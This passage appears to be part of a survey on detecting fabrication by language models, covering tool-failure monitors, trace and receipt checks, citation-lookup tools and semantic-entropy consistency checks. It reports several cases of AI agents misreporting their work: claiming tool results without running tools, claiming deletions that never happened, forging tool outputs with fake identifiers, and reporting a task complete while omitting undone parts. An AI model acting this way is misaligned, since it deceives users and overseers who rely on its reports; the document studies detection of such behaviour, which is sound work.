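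Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a monitor that also recomputes some results. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a web server, and made tool calls fail in nine ways. The agents gave the right answer in 45.6% of 2,100 runs, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and asserted something wrong or unsupported in 17.3%.

In the monitor, a stronger model watches each step once an error has appeared and can send the agent corrections. The final answer then goes through four checks:

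- Code extracts the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
- If the answer contains no checkable value, the agent has to restate its result.
- If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved. This happens before any objection to a missing value, because a correct total needn't appear in any single output.
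- A language model checks only whether the answer addresses the question.

An objection sends the answer back to the agent for one revision. Kaynar and colleagues used code for most of the checking because an earlier version, which asked a language model whether the answer was a fabrication, raised 118 objections, of which only 46 were to wrong answers and 39 were to correct ones.

The full monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers to 56.3%. Without the last check, fabrication was 13.4%.

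The monitor was much less effective when a tool returned incomplete data. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported a total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The sum was correct for the rows it had, so recalculating from those rows would confirm it. Faults of this kind led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, and the monitor only reduced this to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of 324 such runs, because it starts after a visible error and a truncated table doesn't produce one.

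An answer can also match the record and be wrong because the tool call queried the wrong thing. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* includes an experiment in which software changed one argument of an agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester in a weather query. The receipt for such a call would be valid, and an answer giving Manchester's temperature would match it. When the altered call ran without an error message, 71.0% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 26.3% for the same tasks without the change.

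The validator in that study catches these errors because it also compares the trace with the user's request. An answer counts as correct only if the agent called the required tools, used the right arguments, left the calendar or order book in the right state and reported values that the correct calls return. The validator can check the reported values because the tools are simulators, so it can calculate what they should have returned. This is rarely possible with real tools, but software could still compare the city in the query with the city in the request.

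### What an empty record can show

Each of these checks compares a claim c with a record R, and we can write the result as a score s(c, R). The score depends on c only through what c matches in R, such as a receipt number, a count or a name.

If R is empty, no claim matches anything in it, so every claim with something to look up gets the same score, whether it is true or false. A trace check therefore can't distinguish the real operations research textbook from the invented one.

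Take the earlier list of 100 references, 20 of them invented, and suppose a model wrote all of them without a tool call. The checker has two options:

- Flag every reference. This catches all 20 inventions along with all 80 real works. The precision is 20%, which is simply the share of inventions in the list.
- Pass every reference. There are no false alarms, and all 20 inventions get through.

When a model makes no tool call, the log is empty, so the check gives invented and real references the same score and its AUC is 0.5. Changing the threshold can't separate equal scores, and stronger signatures would only protect an empty log. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* describes the same limit in its own monitor, which can't detect fabrication without a tool call because there is no tool result to check.

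As a rough illustration, 71.2% of the claims that NabaOS rated "ungrounded" in Basu's results were correct. A warning on every such claim would therefore be right 28.8% of the time, and the system has no way to choose which ones to warn about. NabaOS could do much better where it had receipts to compare with. Only 23.4% of the claims it rated "unreliable" were correct, so a warning on those would be right 76.6% of the time.

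The 71.2% figure is unreliable, however. The table that reports it describes the ungrounded class as opinion with no ground truth, and it is unclear how anyone could score that. The text beside the table instead describes the class as claims from the model's parametric knowledge and treats the figure as a base rate of accuracy. The class also includes answers without tags, even if a tool result supports them. The figure is good enough to illustrate the arithmetic, but I wouldn't use it to estimate how often models are right from memory.

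An empty trace does give the reader some information. In Basu's results, 98.7% of fully verified claims were correct, so a reader choosing between a verified claim and an ungrounded one should prefer the verified one. A developer could also reasonably refuse to show references unless the model has searched for them. But if a model gives three references from memory and one is invented, the empty trace lowers confidence in all three equally and doesn't help the reader find the invented one.

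A checker could also test the claim itself, for example by searching for the title in a catalogue or asking the model about it again. This can distinguish a real book from an invented one, but the evidence comes from the catalogue or the second answer, not from the trace.

### Claims about tools that never ran

As noted earlier, a complete trace can still disprove a claim about the session itself, such as "I searched the library catalogue".

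*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* counted how often 13 agents reported a tool's result without running any tool. A simple rule flagged a trace if no tool returned anything but the answer asserted a result or a completed action. Refusals and statements of intent didn't count. The rates ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini-2.0-Flash at 38.5%. They come from the runs in which software altered the agent's first tool call, if it made one.

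These rates are lower bounds because the rule caught only 66.3% of the cases flagged by another language model used as a judge. The judge agreed with 96.4% of the rule's flags. Its estimate for Gemini-2.0-Flash was 65.5%. No human has labelled these cases yet, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

These numbers partly reflect the software around the models. Most of the cases among proprietary models arose because that software accepted a final answer without running the tool request before it. The model had in effect written a predicted result before the tool could return one. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of traces with this software and in 93.5% with the standard function-calling interface. Developers could prevent much of this fabrication by stopping the model's output after each tool request, or by rejecting any final answer that follows a request the software hasn't run.

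People who read only the answers often miss this kind of fabrication. Three annotators judged 100 of the answers without seeing what the tools should have returned. The validator could also check 85 of these, and its verdict differed from the annotators' majority verdict on 18. A later comparison with the correct tool results supported the validator in 16 of the 18 and was ambiguous in the other two. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result.

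Automatic grading of the text can fail in the same way. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% on a test that checks whether the answer contains words from a reference text, but only 5.6% with the validator. It ran no tool in 94% of those traces. Its answers passed the word test because they mentioned the right city or event.

Most of these models are now old, but some newer ones still misreport what they have done. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps. Each task put some pressure on the agent, such as a broken tool, a limit on queries or a message from someone claiming authority. A language model then compared the agent's reports with the execution record. Among the runs it could decide, it judged the reports misleading in 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5.

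In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota in a Gmail cleanup task, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread, but the trace shows that it deleted nothing. The overall rates warrant more caution because the judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was one of the nine models tested, and because the tasks were designed to put agents under pressure.

The log has to come from outside the model. In another run, GLM 5.3 FlashX was supposed to return an Amazon order, but its tool calls ended in authentication and other errors. It then wrote what looked like tool outputs into its response, complete with return identifiers, and claimed success. A checker that read only the model's text could have mistaken the forged outputs for real ones, but the separate execution record didn't contain them.

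Comparing each claim with the trace is not always enough, because a report can mislead by leaving something out. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the songs a user had asked for but abandoned the removals the user had also requested. It then reported the additions and marked the task complete. Only a comparison with the original request shows that the removals were missing.

If the record of tool calls shows that a search the model claimed to have run never happened, the reference that came with the claim may still be real. A checker that rejects all such references will reject some real works. This policy may be sensible when a model has just misdescribed what it did, but it relies on a judgement about the model's reliability rather than evidence about the reference.

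### Documents in the prompt

A session can have a usable record even when the model calls no tool. If a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary, the article can serve as the record, and software can search it for each quotation, name and number in the summary. In the earlier case where a user asked which of eleven numbers add up to 389, comparing the answer with the prompt would have exposed the two numbers that were not on the list.

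Prose is harder to compare than numbers. One method that Basu compared with NabaOS measured how similar each claim was in meaning to the text a tool had returned. It caught only 52% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 18% of the clean responses, often because a correct claim used different words. The same difficulty would arise with a pasted article.

The checker can only use the article to check claims about what it contains. If the summary adds that a later study confirmed the findings, and cites it, the article can't show whether that study exists, so the record of tool calls has nothing to check that claim against.

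### Real figures beside an invented explanation

Many answers combine tool results with material from memory. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes a case from September 3, 2026, when he was preparing that paper with Fable 5, an Anthropic model. In several responses, the model presented accurate tables drawn from the experiment's result files. In the same responses it made three claims about the paper that had no basis:

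- It gave the wrong purpose for one of the project's scripts.
- It stated that the paper had no test involving long chains of linked look-ups, although the main test has questions with up to five.
- It drew up the objections that a hostile reviewer might make, based on a description of the panel of tested models that it had not verified.

According to Sánchez, the accurate tables and the invented claims had the same tone. He became suspicious because the model's account of the experiment was inconsistent, and he confirmed the errors by opening the source documents. The model then generated a statement admitting that the tables were real and the rest was fabricated. This admission is weak evidence, since a model may also agree with a mistaken accusation, so the check against the source documents is what settles the matter. This is a single self-reported case, so it can't show how common such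 mixtures are.

This example is still a useful test for the checks described above. A check that looked only at whether the session had used tools would pass the whole answer. The first check in Kaynar and colleagues' monitor might pass it too, because it flags an answer only if none of the main values appears in a tool output, so a single accurate figure is enough to pass. The AgentLTL rule is stricter because it requires every item to appear, but the false description of the script may contain nothing to look for except the script's name, in which case it would pass if any tool had listed that file.

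NabaOS would do better in principle because it treats each claim separately. The tables would match their receipts. The statement that the paper had no test of long chains is a claim of absence, so it would need a receipt for a search that found nothing, but only if the model tagged it as a claim of absence. If the model tagged it as ungrounded, it would get the same label as any correct remark the model made from memory.

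Checking each claim against the tool results therefore confirms the tables but leaves other claims that no result supports. The check cannot distinguish true explanations from invented ones among those claims, just as it cannot when the record contains no tool calls.

Sánchez argues for attaching a receipt to every claim, and he uses the term more broadly than Basu does. He means a pointer that a third party can verify against a fixed file, unlike a citation, which is a pointer the model generates. He adds that the reader must be able to open the file. In his own case the files were available, and reading them was enough to refute the model's account of the script and the test.

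## Looking references up in outside databases

When a model makes no tool call, this rules out only checks that compare its answer with sources it retrieved. A reader or a program can still do a lookup check, which means searching for the model's references in an outside database such as a library catalogue.

### From a line of text to a verdict

Li and colleagues built a checker called CiteTracer around the 12 error codes described earlier. Six are for errors in particular fields, three are for unsettled cases, and three are for correct references, including those with an abbreviated venue or a shortened author list.

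The first step is to find the references. In a PDF, a text-recognition model marks each entry in the bibliography, and a second model rereads an image of the entry to correct misread characters. A chatbot's answer is already text, so finding the references is easier, but references in conversation are often vague. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* includes queries such as "Chaki ieee25", which could mean several papers. Between 15% and 19% of its test queries led to the wrong paper, whichever search method the model used.

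CiteTracer then splits the reference into fields and looks for matching records in four stages, from the cheapest to the broadest:

1. It checks a store of references it has already verified, which starts out as a copy of the computer science bibliography DBLP.
2. It opens any link in the reference.
3. It queries eight scholarly databases at once, including PubMed and Crossref, which holds publishers' records for DOIs.
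4. It searches the web.

The search stops as soon as the evidence indicates that the reference is real. The software first compares each field using fixed rules that ignore differences in capitals, punctuation and known abbreviations. If a single record matches every field, the software accepts the reference without calling a language model. Otherwise a language model examines the differences, for example whether "G. Hao" and "Gao Hao" are the same person. Doubtful cases go to one of three judges, which are language models with separate instructions for correct, unsettled and hallucinated references. Replacing the three judges with a single general one lowered the F1 score for unsettled cases, which combines precision with the share caught, from 95.8 to 20.8.

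If any of the databases holds the real operations research textbook, its title and authors both match and the search ends. The closest record to the invented entry, *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, is probably the real textbook. The authors match but the title doesn't, so the search continues to the web and should end with a title error. CiteTracer gave the right code to all 200 references with altered titles in Li and colleagues' test, so it would probably catch this one.

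That code covers both a real book with a garbled title and a title that a model made up. The two can look identical, so the code alone doesn't show whether the book is invented.

Simpler checkers turn the comparison of titles into a number. A common measure counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, then divides by the length of the longer title:

similarity = 100 × (1 − changes / length of longer title)

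The invented title has 55 characters, 20 of which are the added words and spaces, so its similarity to the real title is 63.6. What happens next depends on the tool's thresholds. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCiteChecker*, require a similarity of 90. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, counts anything from 50 to 85 as a careless citation of a real work. The AtomGPT checker, which Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe and test, combines three similarities:

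score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

If a field is missing, the title's score takes its place. The invented textbook has no journal, so with the same title measure it would score 0.75 × 63.6 + 25 = 72.7.

| Checker | Rule | Result for the invented textbook |
|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | Title similarity below 90 is suspicious | Suspicious |
| İlter's audit | Title similarity of 50 to 85 is careless | Real work, carelessly cited |
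| AtomGPT | Combined score of 60 to 79 is partial | Partial match |

These results follow from the published rules, not from running the tools, and assume that the real textbook is the closest record. A title measure that ignored extra words would give the invented title a score of 100, and AtomGPT's formula would rate the book as verified.

### Results on large test sets

Li and colleagues report a score of 97.1% for CiteTracer on each of two test sets, but the scores measure different things. The first set has 2,450 synthetic citations, made from real references by changing selected fields or leaving them alone. CiteTracer gave 97.1% of them the right code, when the three codes for correct references are counted as one. The second set has 957 fabricated citations that the organisers of two conferences had flagged in rejected submissions. CiteTracer labelled 929 of these (97.1%) as hallucinated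 and the other 28 as unsettled. Because the second set contains no genuine references, it doesn't measure how often CiteTracer raises false alarms.

On the synthetic set, CiteTracer labeled 34 of 1,023 genuine references as hallucinated (3.3%) when it received them as clean database entries, and 69 of 1,015 (6.8%) when it had to read them from a PDF. Much of the difficulty is therefore in reading the PDF correctly.

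I expect more false alarms in ordinary use. The genuine references in the synthetic set came from databases that CiteTracer searches, so it contains no real works that those databases lack. The set also mainly tests the detection of errors in details, since only 200 of the 1,156 citations in its hallucinated class have a false title. The rest have errors in fields such as the year or venue.

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels each citation as exact, minor error or major error. The system searches for the closest publication, and a language model scores the match from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7.25 means exact, and a score below 1.25 means major error. If a link leads to a real paper but the titles differ, a second model reviews the case. The system correctly labeled 88.9% of 792 physics citations.

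Khajavi and colleagues also gave the citations directly to chatbots, with and without web search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 70.1% correctly from memory and 81.6% with search, while GPT 5.4 improved from 64.8% to 73.7%. So outside records add information that these models can't supply from memory. CiteCheck achieved an F1 score of 98.3 for major errors, but these errors were easier to detect because the instructions for creating them asked for an invented name in every title. One resulting citation was to a paper about the "HelioTrace Method". A search for such a name finds nothing, whereas the invented textbook's title contains only familiar words.

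*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026) uses only the labels "real" and "fake". Its checker had a precision of 94.7% on a generated test set but 74.9% on references from real manuscripts. Most of this drop occurred because 41% of the references in the generated set were fake, compared with 14% in the manuscripts. Had the false positive rate stayed at 3.8%, precision would still have fallen to about 80%. The rest of the drop occurred because the false positive rate rose to 5.2%.

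The same test gives reason not to use a general chatbot as the checker. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the generated set, but it wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 from real manuscripts. Shi and colleagues looked into the leading chatbots' poor results and found that these systems didn't reliably search even when told to. A tool trace is useful here because it can show whether the checker looked the references up or judged them from memory.

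Some chatbots may now do better. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, gave two of them step-by-step instructions and 100 citations from student dissertations, including ten to invented works. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine. The pilot was very small, and the paper doesn't report how many genuine references the chatbots flagged.

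### Five public tools on the same references

Reference checkers do less well in independent tests. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr ran five public checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified by hand that 71 were sound and 33 had problems, including wrong authors, wrong identifiers and works nobody could find.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
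|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

HalRef's flags were no more precise than flagging all 104 references, which would have given a precision of 32%. The other four did better, but about half of their flags were false alarms.

Badalova and Mayr list faulty extraction from PDFs, sensitivity to formatting, gaps in databases and limits on queries as common causes. They don't say which cause produced which error, but the design of each tool offers some clues:

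- **RefChecker** searches five databases and uses a language model to search the web for suspicious cases. It missed only one problem reference, but it flagged half of the sound ones.
- **CheckIfExist** compares title, authors, journal, year and identifier with three databases. Comparing so many fields catches more errors, but any incomplete record can raise a false alarm.
- **Hallucinator** consults the most databases, which may explain why it flagged fewer sound references than those two.
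- **HalRef** expects either a ready-made bibliography file or a PDF in the layout of one family of language-processing conferences. Other layouts may well confuse it.
- **HalluCiteChecker** compares only titles, so it can't notice wrong authors under a correct title. It also searches only three collections, which mostly cover computing and neighbouring sciences.

The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document, so the ranking could easily change. Results also depend heavily on the test, as Hallucinator caught 88% of the problem references here but only 24% of the hallucinated class in Li and colleagues' synthetic set. Its verdict depends on title and author, and most of the errors in that set were in other fields.

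### Genuine works that look invented

A failed search can mean that the work doesn't exist, that no database lists it, or that the query was wrong. Wrong queries can be common. In İlter's audit of 5,514 citations in AI survey papers, his software could not match 939. He attributes 737 of these failures (78.5%) to text garbled by the PDF reader, and only 48 resembled no record at all. But he sorted the failures by title similarity, not by hand, so some of the 737 could be invented titles that partly resemble real ones. *Testing Our Foundations*, which did check by hand, likewise found that most suspicious references in computing education were mismatched records, valid variants or ordinary mistakes.

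Databases of journal articles often lack books, technical reports, software pages and blog posts. İlter acknowledges that his method can't distinguish a work that nobody has indexed from one that doesn't exist. HalluCiteChecker might flag the real operations research textbook because collections of computing papers may not include a textbook on planning. CiteTracer puts non-academic sources in its unsettled class, which avoids wrongly labeling them fabricated but leaves a person to check them.

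Translated titles are also hard to match. *Kritik der reinen Vernunft* and *Critique of Pure Reason* are the same book, but the titles share few letters in the same order. A checker that has only the German record will reject the English title unless it also searches for translations. Author names are similarly hard to match when databases transliterate them differently.

Even a well-indexed paper can fail the check if the database doesn't respond. Neralla and colleagues note that Semantic Scholar, the only index their tool searches, sometimes returns nothing when it receives too many queries. The tool then gives the reference a score of zero, as though the work did not exist. A general web search is not a reliable substitute. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, a model with only web search missed 30.1% of real papers, compared with 1–2% when it could search DBLP.

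Failing to find a reference is strong evidence that it doesn't exist if it is supposedly an article in a well-indexed journal, but weak evidence if it is a local government report. A checker should therefore report "not found" separately from "does not exist" and list the databases it searched.

### Invented works that look genuine

The opposite error is to accept an invented reference as real because it closely resembles a real one. Neralla and colleagues ran their tool on the 100 faulty NeurIPS citations that Ansari had classified. It rated 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial matches and 6 as verified. The six had title scores between 92.9 and 100.

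In two of them, the tool failed to extract any authors. Its formula replaced the missing author score with the title score, so a convincing title counted twice. In another two, most or all of the authors also matched the real paper. The remaining two had weak author matches, but a perfect title match outweighed them. With a perfect title, an author score of 33.3 and no journal, the formula gives 83.3, just above the threshold of 80.

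Authors were the best clue in this set. Average similarity was 62.4 for titles but only 8.0 for authors, which suggests that a checker should give authors more weight. That wouldn't help with the invented textbook, which has the right authors but the wrong title. The one fabrication that Gemini missed in Ali and Elawady's pilot also had a title close to a real publication's.

A stricter title threshold would catch more of these references, but it would also reject references to real works that omit a subtitle or contain a misprint. A similarity score can't distinguish a misprinted title from an invented one if both differ from the real title by the same amount. A person can sometimes tell them apart by checking other details, such as whether the page range fits the real work.

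### Real works that don't support the claim

CiteTracer would rate the SimpleQA citation from HalluHard as correct, although the cited paper contradicts the model's claim. Khajavi and colleagues say that CiteCheck doesn't test whether a paper supports a claim. The checker in *CiteAudit* also compares only bibliographic details.

Testing support is a separate job. Ali and Elawady recommend it as a third stage, after checks of existence and details:

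1. Choose the references that carry the main argument.
2. Retrieve the cited passage, or at least the abstract.
3. Decide whether it supports the specific claim, exaggerates it or concerns something else.

They suggest checking whether the source supports the claim for only a sample of references, because this takes much more work than a lookup. Their pilot didn't measure how well this check performs. An abstract may not mention the relevant result, and the full text may be behind a paywall. The judgement can also be difficult, for example when a study of one hospital is cited for a claim about hospitals in general.

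### Claims with no index to search

A lookup requires a specific item to search for and a database that would list it if it existed. It works best when the database is complete. If the official index for a programming language has no package called pandas-pro, the standard command can't install it from there. Bibliographic databases are less complete but cover much of the scientific literature. Many invented details can't be checked this way because no comparable database covers them.

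Suppose a model writes that 62% of night-shift nurses skip their breaks, and names no source. A search might find surveys that report 48% in one country and 70% in another. Neither survey refutes the claim, because the claim doesn't specify a country, a year or what counts as skipping a break. If the search finds nothing, the figure could still come from an unpublished survey. A checker can say that the number has no visible support, but many correct numbers have none either.

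Anecdotes are even harder to check. A model might illustrate a point about focus with an unnamed furniture company that halved its product range and doubled its profits. There is no name to look up, and because some company has probably done roughly this, even a matching news story wouldn't show that the model was describing that company.

Evidence of a private event may exist without being public. Nobody indexes what a manager promised in a meeting, or whether Alexa Wilkins, an example from Kalai and Vempala, had a tuna sandwich last Tuesday. An outside search would therefore return nothing whether or not the event happened. The people involved may remember, and an email or calendar entry might settle the question for someone with access to it.

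Looking in a public database doesn't help check a claim that names no source, just as a trace check doesn't help when the log is empty. If the model names a source, the checker can at least search for it. A reader could therefore ask the model for a source, though a model without search may invent one.

### Time and disclosure

Lookups are far slower than receipt checks. CiteCheck took an average of 8.7 seconds per citation to search for a matching record, before any language model judged the match. The search took 6.3 seconds for exact citations and 13.0 for fabricated ones, because a search for a work that doesn't exist has to run through every stage. At the average rate, checking ten references one after another would take almost a minute and a half.

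Checking many references at once reduces the average time per reference. CiteTracer processes about one every two seconds in bulk, and Shi and colleagues' system needs 11.2 seconds for ten. These speeds are acceptable for a conference screening submissions, but a chatbot user would notice the delay. Heavy parallel use can also exceed the databases' query limits, which may leave gaps in the evidence. Looking up only references that a less resource-intensive check has marked as doubtful can reduce the load.

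Each query also gives information to the service that receives it. Sakai and colleagues worry about reviewers who upload confidential manuscripts to outside services, and the same concern applies to private conversations. A list of papers about a rare disease may reveal a diagnosis, and a list about one chemical process may reveal a company's plans. CiteCheck's main configuration can send a single reference to Anthropic, OpenAI, Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and arXiv.

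A careful checker would extract the references locally and send out only titles and authors, which keeps the rest of the conversation private. If an outside model judges whether a source supports a claim, the checker has to send the claim too. HalluCiteChecker sends nothing out because it searches downloaded databases, which takes only seconds on an ordinary laptop. However, it will miss any genuine work that those databases don't contain.

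## Asking again and comparing the answers

A lookup works only if some database would list the work, and it usually sends the query to a third party. A checker can avoid both problems by asking more questions of the model that wrote the answer. If the model has learned who wrote a book, it should name the same people every time. If it makes the names up, they will often change, just as DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

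### Direct and indirect questions

Agrawal and colleagues (2023) seem to have been the first to use this idea to detect invented references without any outside source. They compared asking the model whether a title exists (a direct query) with asking it for a detail of the work, in this case its authors (an indirect query).

A direct query can easily miss an invented title, because the only possible answers are yes and no. An indirect query, such as asking who wrote the paper, has far more possible answers. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer and picks at random from 20 plausible author lists. Three separate answers will all match only 1 time in 400, whereas three yes-or-no answers chosen by coin toss will all match 1 time in 4. Detectives use the same principle when they interview witnesses separately with open-ended questions.

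Each question needs a fresh session. A model continues the text already in the conversation, so it could otherwise copy the names it gave the first time.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the difference with the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When asked directly, the model answered that the paper existed. When asked who wrote it, the model named Gelles, Moitra and Sahai in one session and Braverman, Garg, Pankratov and Weinstein in another.

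The full experiment used 200 topics drawn at random from a standard classification of computing. Six models each listed five titles per topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. A title counted as real if a Bing search for the exact phrase returned any results. Four computer scientists checked 100 of these labels, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99.

The team worded the direct query in three ways and took ten answers to each. The first wording asked only whether the reference existed, the second mentioned that a language model had generated it, and the third also supplied other titles for comparison. The score was the share of answers containing "yes". For the indirect query, the model listed the reference's authors in three sessions. It then compared the lists in pairs and estimated how much the names overlapped, because ordinary string matching had proved inaccurate for names.

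| Model | Invented titles | Best single method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | Direct, plain wording (AUC 0.887), just ahead of indirect (0.878) |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | Direct, mentioning a language model |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | Direct, mentioning a language model |

Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best AUC for every model. But no method worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models. A weak model often can't name a real work's authors either, so its answers vary whether or not the title is real.

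Agrawal and colleagues print indirect scores for 120 titles. Keeping only titles that score above 0.5 would retain 21 of 30 real works and 2 of 30 invented ones from GPT-4's list, and 16 of 30 real works and 1 of 30 invented ones from ChatGPT's. This filter would remove nearly all the invented works, but also 30% of GPT-4's real works and 47% of ChatGPT's.

An indirect check on GPT-4 used about 580 tokens per title. Agrawal and colleagues called their methods "impractically expensive" and conceded that searching a publication index would detect invented references more accurately. Asking again is more useful for claims that no index covers, such as the earlier statistic that 62% of night-shift nurses skip their breaks. A checker could ask for the figure in several sessions and see whether it stays near 62%.

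SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applies the idea to whole passages. The model writes several more passages from the same prompt, and any sentence in the original passage that the new ones don't support is suspect. The method needs no database or access to the model's internals.

### Semantic entropy

Answers written as sentences are harder to compare because different wordings can mean the same thing, as with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore measure how widely the answers vary in meaning. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. When asked the same question repeatedly, one model sometimes named the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes named a different mutation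 of the same gene.

The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness in the choice of words for the answers to differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. Another language model judges this, comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the answers in a group.

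Suppose we ask the model who wrote a paper, and nine of the ten answers give the same authors while one gives others. Then H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| How the ten answers divide | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1.28 |
| All different | 2.30 |

Raising e to the power H gives the equivalent number of equally likely answers, which is 1.4 for the 9–1 split and 3.6 for the 4–3–2–1 split.

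This is the "discrete" version, which only counts answers. The standard version adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in each group, so it needs access to those probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly.

The entropy is calculated from all the sampled answers to a question. If a user received the odd answer in the 9–1 split, the low entropy would be falsely reassuring, so a checker should also find out which group the user's answer falls into.

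Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the software treated these as different meanings and wrongly predicted a confabulation. The same mistake could happen with author lists. "Hillier and Lieberman wrote it" entails that Hillier wrote it, but not the other way round, so the software could put a shortened list in a separate group. The overlap score that Agrawal and colleagues used would count the two lists as a partial match.

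Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and arithmetic. The models answered without the reference passages that normally accompany some of these questions. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.687 for a simple classifier reading the model's activations. The test counted every wrong answer, including errors that a model repeats consistently, which semantic entropy isn't designed to catch. None of the questions asked for references, so these results are only a rough guide to how well the method would detect invented ones.

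### Long answers and the cost of sampling

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and generating it again won't produce the same claims in the same order. If a sentence gives a chemist's birthplace, the sentence in the same position in the new version might describe her family instead. The two sentences differ in meaning but don't contradict each other.

Farquhar and colleagues have a language model split the text into separate claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer, such as "Where was she born?" The original model answers each question three more times. The software calculates the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averages the entropy over that claim's questions.

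They tried this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The method predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. A variant of that question, which also shows the model other sampled answers, did slightly better than the method once the system withheld the most doubtful 20% of claims.

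The computation required adds up quickly. Comparing ten answers to one short question takes 18 entailment judgements if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ. The biographies contained about seven claims each, so with two questions per claim and three answers per question, checking one biography would take 42 new answers, plus the work of extracting the claims and comparing the results. Checking a bibliography of 20 references, with ten answers about each, would take 200 answers.

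Later work tries to reduce the computation the method needs. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains classifiers to predict it from the model's activations.

A more basic problem is that the samples may be too similar. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), models trained to follow instructions may give answers that differ little in meaning even when the models are uncertain, which makes the entropy misleadingly low. More random sampling increases variety, but it takes more compute and makes the answers less stable. The paper instead proposes training the model to give more diverse answers.

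*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) criticises semantic entropy itself, because the probabilities of whole answers can shift a lot when the model changes slightly. *Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes a different measure for cases where entropy fails. Semantic entropy is still a standard comparison, and *OpenHalDet* (2026) includes it in a benchmark of hallucination detectors. But Farquhar and colleagues tested it on models from 2023, and if newer models' answers vary less, the reported AUC of 0.790 may be too high for current models.

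### The same false answer every time

None of these methods catches the invented operations research textbook. GPT-4 named the real book's authors in all three sessions, so the indirect score was perfect, and ten such answers would have an entropy of zero. GPT-4 was almost as consistent about another invented title, "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization". In two of three sessions, it named John W. Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*.

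Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took wrong answers to trivia and science questions and had the model answer each question 15 more times. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 new answers meant the same as the original. They then tested how well semantic entropy separated each kind of error from correct answers, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

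| Kind of error | AUC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Answers vary | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Same wrong answer every time | 0.36 to 0.54 |

The second result is partly true by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors because they did not vary. It can fall below 0.5 when some correct answers vary and so look more suspicious than the errors.

They also found that, across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The errors that remain in a larger model are therefore harder to catch by asking again. For example, suppose the AUC is 0.90 for varying errors and 0.45 for consistent ones. The overall AUC is then 0.86 if a tenth of the errors are consistent and 0.68 if half are.

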